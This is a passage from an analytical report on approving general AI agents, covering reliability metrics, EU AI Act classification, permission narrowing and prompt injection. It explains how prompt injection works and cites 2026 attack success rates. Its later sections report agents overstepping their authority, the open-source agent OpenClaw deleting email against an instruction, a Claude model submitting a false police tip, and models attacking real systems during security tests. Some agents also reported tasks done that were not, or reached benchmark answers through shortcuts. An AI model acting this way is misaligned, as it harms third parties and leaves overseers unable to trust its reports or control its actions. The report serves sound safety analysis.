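*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that general agents have no fixed profile of this kind. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers didn't list. This is a much better argument than the one based on the 10³⁴ sequences, because a larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong mix of tasks.

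Rabanser and colleagues add that the classical definition of reliability needs a clear idea of failure, which is often missing for agents. In one of their hypothetical cases, an airline's agent correctly changes a customer's booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller really was the customer, but a thief who guessed a reference could get past the agent the same way, so a test that checks only the booking would miss the problem.

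The definition also requires stable operating conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system had almost the same task but different customers, and it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

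Testers also lack an accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Huo and colleagues report that developers instead decide this project by project. In open-source agent projects, only about 7–8% of tests cover areas such as security, privacy and performance.

### Measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the requests, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. Their twelve measures of reliability fall into four groups. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes corrections to the study's first draft.

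| Dimension | What it covers | One measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives faults and changes | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence is informative | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
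| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with no violation | 0.67–0.99 |

For outcome consistency, let *p̂* be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The score for that task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, and a company could avoid giving it the other 40%. An agent that succeeds three times in five on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04, and no assessor could say which tasks are safe to give it.

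Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall figure averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

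The contrast between accuracy and reliability is somewhat smaller than it looks. Consistent failure counts as consistency, so the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, and weak agents started with fairly high scores. The worst accuracy result is about four times as far from a perfect score as the best, and the worst reliability result is about 2.4 times as far. Reliability still lags, but it has improved. The study also used only one harness for each test and did not cover the later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

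The most accurate agent's score for telling its successes from its failures matters more for approval. It was 0.54, barely better than guessing, so a company can't safely let that agent finish the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a clerk.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, that unattended high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering. By the sampling formula, demonstrating that accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 tasks without a failure. They still want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial.

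Any such threshold depends on the quality of the test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, which is why only 26 remained. The Princeton team also found that its agents could reach GAIA's answers, in one case through a file in a folder they could open. Some went straight to websites that host copies of the test, which a fraud model could not have done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the decision to deploy an agent can change with the sample of tasks or the choice of judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and even a large sample may contain none of the catastrophic ones.

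### The risk assessor's decision

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes how these difficulties affect approval inside a company. Conventional risk management requires assessors to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it. A general agent's possible activities can't be listed, and it may behave differently on two identical requests. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, because assessors won't authorise behaviour that they can't characterise or guarantee.

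Reid and colleagues don't say how many agents have stalled in this way, and they base their picture of the market on conversations with people in marketplaces, insurance, finance and start-ups. That picture does fit what they found companies using in mid-2026. Inside companies, agents mostly did work that a person could review or a program could test, such as writing code. Agents that dealt with customers followed tight scripts and had strict limits.

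This obstacle exists only where someone's job is to assess risk. People who install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home approve it themselves, whether or not they have thought about the risks.

### Approval by intended purpose

The same difficulty arises in European law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

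Gardhouse and colleagues describe two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. Or its provider can intend it for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. Organisations that use the system must follow its instructions and assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

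Separate duties already apply to companies that make general-purpose models. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. But these rules concern the model, so complying with them does not mean that any particular use of an agent built on it has been approved.

Suppose a company buys an agent whose instructions describe it as an assistant for office work, which is in none of the eight areas. On Monday it tidies calendars. On Tuesday a manager types, "Go through these 80 applications and pick ten people to interview." Selecting job applicants is a listed use, even though the agent's software, permissions and supplier haven't changed.

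The Act partly addresses this, because a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. In this example, the employer might then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for an agent that another company built. The manager may not know that anything has changed. A supplier can exclude recruitment in its instructions, but that won't stop the agent from sorting the applications.

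Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act makes assumptions that hold less well for agents: that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. They also think accuracy and consistency are poor measures of whether an agent performs its task well, and that robustness comes closest. Their criticism applies best to agents sold for general use. A provider that sells an agent only for screening job applicants has stated its purpose, so the Act can classify the agent as usual.

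Regulators could classify systems in a way that depends less on their stated purpose. The OCC's framework for American bank examiners does this, but it doesn't give a supplier a certificate to show customers.

### Narrowing the agent

One way to get an agent approved is to restrict what it can do until the old assessment covers it, which Reid and colleagues describe as the usual response. For example, the company could remove the invoice agent's browser and general email access and leave it three tools: one to read an invoice, one to draft a payment to a supplier already on file, and one to refer a case to a clerk.

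An agent with three tools can still produce about 3.5 billion sequences of tool calls over 20 steps. The assessor doesn't need to list them, because none of them can release a payment or change a supplier's bank details. The assessor only needs to approve that limit and test whether it holds. The same reasoning would apply to 10³⁴ sequences, as long as the limit holds.

A company that narrows its agent loses much of what it was paying for. If an invoice arrives with new bank details, the narrowed agent can't search old emails for an explanation or write to the supplier, and can only pass the case to a clerk. Reid and colleagues accept that narrow agents can be very valuable where a company has large numbers of similar decisions, but say this approach leaves agents with mainly procedural tasks.

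Developers also give up some of an agent's usefulness to reduce its risks. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of an agent product. Each developer mapped the causes and consequences of a risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls against both. The controls often limited the agent's autonomy or the complexity of its goals, the features that made the product useful. The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their controls worked.

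Their examples show why they accepted the loss. A security team had flagged one developer's IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". Another developer had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the product more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability". Nineteen of the 35 interviewees named inaccuracy as a risk, and eight worried that agents would break the policies written into their prompts. The interviewees all worked at one company, and the interviews cannot establish how often such failures occur.

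An agent with narrower permissions can also make mistakes in the tasks it is still allowed to do. The three-tool agent could draft a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount. Permissions control who can receive money, but they don't determine whether a disputed invoice is fair.

### Approval during operation

The alternative is to approve an agent's work as it happens. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents might submit their plans for approval, so that the assessor no longer has to approve the agent as a whole. A plan for one task is a short list of steps, which a person can assess even if nobody can describe everything the agent might do.

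Reviewing a plan for every task takes time. If an agent does 40 tasks a day and each plan takes three minutes to read, the reviewer spends two hours a day reading plans. If a quarter of the tasks need a new plan because something unexpected happens, that adds another half hour. Each task also has to wait until the reviewer is free.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, where approval fatigue sets in. But they may have rejected many of those plans for being clumsy, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

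An approved plan is also no use if the agent departs from it. One remedy that Reid and colleagues describe, for the related problem of leaked data, is to have the agent write its plan as a program. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations. This restores some of what the softbot's planner offered in 1994, since software can check the plan before it runs. But the agent can't change the plan partway through when it finds something surprising.

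Software can check individual actions too. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a "verified wrapper", a small program around the agent that engineers can verify even though they can't verify the agent. For example, it might block any payment larger than the invoice. Somebody still has to approve the wrapper in advance, but the old methods suit it because it is a narrow program. They leave open which rules a wrapper can check and what should happen after it rejects an action.

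A company could also treat an agent like an apprentice and widen its duties as its record grows. Reid and colleagues mention this option but note that an AI system can't be punished or held answerable, so a person would have to remain accountable for it. The agent's record may also stop being a reliable guide if its model changes. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an outside supplier can change the underlying model even if the bank using it changes nothing. They would combine tests before use with continuous monitoring. At 40 tasks a day, an agent needs 75 working days to complete 3,000 tasks, and its supplier may well have released a new model by then.

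### What each position gains and loses

The boundary argument helps supporters of established engineering most. An assessor who can rule out an agent's worst effects doesn't need to predict its steps, so the huge number of possible sequences of steps is no reason to abandon approval in advance. But these supporters have to give up the idea that a general agent can go through the same process as a fraud model and remain general. Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of established engineering, are among the researchers who found that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents.

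The missing operational profile supports the view that agents are a new hazard. Approval that starts from a list of uses assumes such a profile exists, so it fails for a general agent. But this applies to agents with broad access and open-ended tasks, and much less to the narrow ones that assessors are approving. The reliability scores also offer little support for fears about loss of control, because Rabanser and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes and left out deliberate attacks and questions of alignment.

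Approval during operation can replace one difficult decision by a trained assessor with thousands of small ones by busy users, so those who think human supervision was already failing have reason to worry. Their case is weaker where a verified program makes the routine checks and people see only a few plans a day. Even then, a company has to decide which plans a person must review before the agent starts work.

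## Whether an agent can tell its user's orders from other text

An approved plan is useful only while the agent keeps working for the person who approved it. The agent reads emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and some of these contain instructions. Attackers can plant instructions where they expect an agent to find them, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

### Orders and data in older systems

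In most narrow automation, the design determined which inputs were orders. A thermostat takes its target from a dial and the room's temperature from a sensor, and no temperature reading can change the target. A refinery's controller gets its limits from engineers and its measurements from instruments. A fraud model receives the amount, time and place of a payment in fixed fields, and uses all of them as evidence for a score.

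False data could still mislead these systems. A drifting sensor could make a controller overheat a tank, and a careful thief could get a low fraud score. But the data could only make the system produce an output its designers had allowed.

Office software also gets its orders in a recognisable form. A button click or a completed form is a clear record of what the user wanted, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to online services. An agent might instead get a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, or a long email thread with a request to deal with it. It then has to work out what the user wants and how much the user has authorised.

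### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on other people's behalf long before general agents existed. By 1975 computer scientists had stated the principle of least privilege, which limits both the damage from an error and the number of programs investigators have to check when something goes wrong.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that had slightly too much access. Around 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered customers a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so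 it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had both its own permission and the customer's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Simple bans didn't solve the problem, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and customers sometimes had good reasons to send output to other folders. Hardy recalls that each new permission rule made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program.

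He preferred a *capability*, a kind of unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and nobody outside Tymshare would have one for the billing file.

### Database injection

At Tymshare the customer's input was still only a file name, whereas in database injection, also called SQL injection after the usual database language, the input becomes a command. An old website might build a database command by pasting in a visitor's search term. An attacker could word the term so that the database treated part of it as a separate command, and could then read or change everything stored there.

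The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database can only treat the text as something to look up. This works for any text, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

David C recalls in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies add language models to most of their software.

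### Prompt injection

In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The model may follow that instruction, although the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first academic account of such indirect attacks on models connected to search and other tools. They demonstrated the attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion software and their own test applications. They argued that a model reading outside text may in effect be running a stranger's program. They also noted that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the steps, which is the same ability companies buy general agents for.

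Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The harness puts the user's request and a supplier's email into the same sequence. It can label them, but the labels are also just tokens. Developers can train the model to give the user priority, but this produces only a tendency. Older kinds of confused deputy can be fixed, whereas David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

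Even if a model received its user's orders and other text through two perfectly separate inputs, the agent would still have to judge which outside instructions the user would want it to follow. There is no legitimate reason to run a search term as a database command, but users often want an agent to follow instructions that it reads. The OSWorld 2.0 expenses task, for example, depends on a tutorial and a later email, so an agent that ignored every instruction outside its user's own message would fail it.

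People have no firm boundary between orders and other text either, and fraudsters regularly talk employees into paying false invoices. Conventional software can have one because its commands have a fixed form. A general agent is flexible like a clerk, but it loses some of that protection as a result.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish figures on how often these attacks work. Gray Swan, a security company, collects attacks from public competitions and tests models on about 1,800 of the most effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated success rate, with 15 attempts per scenario, of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives 1.0% on a nearly identical set. The companies had different safeguards switched on, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the models compare.

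Low success rates still matter because an attacker can send the same text to many people. If agents read a malicious email in 50,000 inboxes, about 50 of them will obey it at a success rate of 0.1%, which was Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt. In a comparable SQL injection attack, parameterised queries would stop all 50,000 attempts.

Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tests Fable 5.1 against automated attackers that Gray Swan has trained on the test scenarios. The attackers get 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test instead uses attacks that people developed against an older model, with ten attempts at each.

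| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Operating a browser | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are software that inspects a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also checks the agent's actions.

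Both coding tests use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate without safeguards rose from 9% to 57%. In February, VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. A score of zero therefore depends as much on the attackers as on the model. Results on desktop tasks improved, from single attempts succeeding 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 without safeguards to 0.07% against Fable 5.1. The two desktop tests may differ in detail.

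The 57% figure overstates the danger in ordinary use. Real attackers can rarely practise on the exact system they want to attack, and 200 attempts would probably attract attention. A separate safeguard also passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It diverted about 64% of the requests in this test, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, though the diverted requests may have been the harder ones. The safeguard, which was meant to prevent misuse, also sent many requests to a model that was easier to deceive.

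Neither company claims to have solved the problem. Anthropic writes that any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model so far against prompt injection. OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

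### Fewer permissions

David C advises designers to assume that an attack will succeed. They should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the damage would be unacceptable, they should restrict the tools or not use a language model. He distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text.

The narrowed invoice agent with three tools does fairly well by this standard, though the narrowing makes it less useful, as already described. Hidden text could at most cause it to draft a false payment to a supplier already on file.

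David C also likes a more flexible rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. After opening a supplier's email, the invoice agent could do only what the supplier could do, such as submit an invoice or ask whether the company has paid one. The email stays in the prompt, so the restriction would have to last until the harness started a new prompt. While restricted, the agent couldn't compare the email with the company's ledger, which is a large part of what the manager wanted it for.

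### Separate handling of untrusted text

Another approach divides the work between two models. One reads the supplier's email but has no tools. It returns a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a date, and ordinary software checks that each has the right format. The other model has the tools but never sees the email. Instructions hidden in the email could still cause the first model to return a wrong amount, but they could not reach the second model and make it change a bank account.

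This brings back the fixed fields of older systems, along with their limits. If the supplier explains that half the order arrived late and offers a discount, there is no field for the explanation. A comments field would solve that but would also give an attacker a way to reach the second model.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related separation for agents that respond to computer break-ins, with tools that read logs kept strictly apart from tools that disconnect a machine or replace its passwords. It also recommends that these agents accept critical evidence only with a signature or other proof of its origin.

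Proving where evidence came from doesn't show that it is true. In one of their examples, an agent reads logs from a compromised source that hides the signs of an intrusion, and the agents do too little in response. Because the logs need not contain any instructions, even a perfect barrier between orders and data would not prevent this, just as it would not stop a fraud model from accepting a good forgery.

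### Agents with their own identity

Many agents act under their user's identity. If a manager's agent changes a supplier's bank details, the records show that the manager did it. South wants companies to replace this impersonation with delegated authority, in which the agent has its own identity and each request shows whom the agent is acting for and within what limits. The accounting system could then accept a change of bank details from the manager but reject the same change from the manager's agent. Investigators could also tell afterwards which of them had made a request.

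South thinks existing login standards can support this for simple cases, such as an agent that uses one company's internal tools while its user is present. They work less well when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps working after its user has left, or passes work to other agents. South found no widely used standard for an agent that serves a team whose members have different rights. The first design of the Model Context Protocol, the common format for connecting agents to services, had no authentication.

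Delegated authority shows who sent a request but not what prompted it. If hidden text leads the agent to draft a false payment, the request still carries the agent's identity and the manager's valid permission. Tymshare first tried to fix its compiler by making it declare which authority it was using for each file. An agent could do the same, but the hidden text could also influence which authority it declares, because the same model reads the text and chooses the authority.

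A capability limited to a single task would give more protection. A request to pay invoice 118 could come with permission to pay only that invoice. But the user would have to grant another permission whenever the agent needed something unexpected. South expects people to face thousands of these permission requests and approve them by reflex. Granting broad permissions in advance would avoid the interruptions but give the agent more access than its task requires.

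### What is substantively new

Programs have misused borrowed permissions since at least Tymshare's compiler. Least privilege still works against this, because software can refuse a request without determining what prompted it. But applying the rule to a general agent now sacrifices more usefulness, since much of that usefulness comes from wide access.

The parameterised query is a safeguard that assumes a program can fix the command before it looks at the data. A general agent often breaks this assumption because it learns what to do from what it reads. Login checks lose some of their value for a similar reason. They establish who started a session, which protects a company only if the same person gives the orders in that session.

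This supports the view that agents are a new hazard more strongly than a count of their possible actions does. Supporters of established engineering can reply that a company doesn't need a firm line between orders and data if the agent has no way to do serious harm. The reply works for the three-tool invoice agent, but not for an agent that can't do its job without private records, outside email and the power to act. The safety of such an agent depends partly on how often attacks get past its model and classifiers, and that rate has to be measured again whenever attackers improve. If new models kept the rate close to zero against attackers trained specifically on them, companies might come to accept the remaining risk, as they accept that a good enough forgery could fool a clerk.

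## Whether agents take steps their users have ruled out

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions even when nobody is trying to mislead them through prompt injection. AI companies disclosed a series of such cases in 2026. Some people blame the companies' weak containment and monitoring, while others blame the models. Part of the problem is specification gaming, which predates general agents. For example, an agent might close disputed invoices to raise its score.

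### A boat race without a finish

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

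Victoria Krakovna and colleagues collected many such cases for Google DeepMind (2020). In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

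Commercial systems have failed their users in similar ways. Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. A click counted as a success even if the viewer left in disgust. YouTube then switched to favouring watch time, which is a better measure but still doesn't show whether people are glad to have watched.

Each case works the same way. The designers measure a proxy for their goal, and the proxy matches the goal in all the behaviour they have imagined. For example, a boat that heads for the finish collects points on the way. The program then searches more widely than its designers did and finds behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal.

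Sometimes designers can repair the measure. The points in CoastRunners were a *shaping reward*, a payment for steps on the way to a goal, and Google DeepMind notes that such payments can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of that rule, designers give each state *s* a value Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* pays

$$F(s,s')=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose Φ is the distance a boat has covered along the course. The boat earns 200 points for sailing from the 100-metre mark to the 300-metre mark and loses 200 for going back. A full circle therefore earns no net points, however often the boat repeats it.

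This fix works only where progress can be measured as a number, as it can on a racecourse but not in a week of office correspondence. A general agent gets its goal in words, so what the user typed may differ from what the user meant.

### A study of delegated authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user has asked of them. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions fell outside it. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but posting on the forum from the user's account falls outside the task.

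The researchers then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and health care. The pressure could come from a file, a message from someone else or an entry in the agent's memory. The sandbox didn't block the unauthorised action, because the study tested whether agents would hold back when they could act. Agents could always finish the task without overstepping. A simulated user answered questions and refused improper proposals, but never volunteered where the limits were.

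Four models attempted every task once with each combination of two reasoning effort levels and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Another model judged the records, and a human checker agreed with 97% of its verdicts on overstepping in a sample of 100. Agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness.

| Comparison | Overstepping in the first group | Overstepping in the second group |
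|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Extra action directly harmful or not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Agents took steps their users had ruled out more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious pressure. That difference is probably not due to chance, although the difference between harmful and harmless actions could be. Developers have trained models heavily against planted instructions, which may explain why ordinary pressure had more effect. The result suggests that defences against prompt injection deal with only part of the problem.

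Agents that asked first overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and field. Asking may not be the cause, since agents may ask more readily when a limit is easy to see. The simulated user was always available and never tired, unlike people who approve hundreds of requests a day.

Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. A company that counted only finished tasks would have scored those runs as successes. Some agents also took unauthorised actions without finishing their tasks. One had to find a quarterly target in its own workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

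Zhang and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built every task from a known failure or a variation on one, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But they also counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task and limited tasks to five minutes, which could have made the measured rate too low. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

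The study also counts unauthorised actions, whether or not the user had forbidden them. Someone who asks an agent to read a forum hasn't told it not to post there. A good human assistant would understand the limit anyway, but failing to infer a limit is different from ignoring a stated one.

### An instruction to wait

A case from February 2026 comes closer to an agent disobeying an order. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The setup had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to its host computer.

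By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the record of the task to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent therefore violated an explicit instruction that was probably no longer in its prompt. A login that could read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions even without the instruction. A conventional script, by contrast, would keep a "wait for approval" step however large the inbox was.

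### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

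In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Although the page contained no description of the killer, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, and submitted the form.

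Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model therefore broke a rule only if a false witness statement counts as destructive, and most people would say it does. Still, the case resembles the boat race in that the designers listed the bad outcomes they had thought of, and the model completed its task in a way they had not listed.

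Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

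An agent's own account of its work can't replace such monitoring. Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other universities, in which agents took destructive actions on the systems they were using. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't.

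### Weak containment or misalignment

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

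At first Anthropic attributed this to faulty containment. Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat whatever they reached as part of a simulation. According to The Decoder, the company classed the incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures, and thought a prompt stating which systems were off limits might have prevented them all.

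By September Anthropic had changed its mind about whether its models had attacked real systems only because they took them for simulated ones. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. If the attacks had happened only because of that mistake, stronger signs that the systems were real should have stopped them. Clearer signs made little difference to the actions of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

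The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A third model had stopped on its own during the original test, once it realised the systems were real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

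Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear loss of control, but the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives their behaviour.

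The change of view carries some weight because admitting that its models were partly at fault was against Anthropic's interest. But the company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separate the two explanations better because the institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise. The agents did not break out of its sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Scientific American reports that across all 122 runs with seven models, only one other run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, included such actions. The rate was about 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other six models combined.

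The large gap between models suggests that the model matters a great deal, though some of the gap may reflect skill, since a model that is worse at hacking may give up or fail before it can affect anyone. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. However, the tests did not show that containment was adequate, because the institute chose to leave internet access on, which it no longer does by default.

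### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations have different implications for the next incident.

| Question | If containment is the main problem | If alignment is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where will it happen? | Where an agent has access that it was not meant to have or did not need | Also where an agent uses only the access its task requires |
| What will a different model change? | Fairly little | The rate may rise or fall sharply |
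| What will full isolation achieve? | It will end the problem | It will prevent outside harm, but the agent will behave the same way inside |

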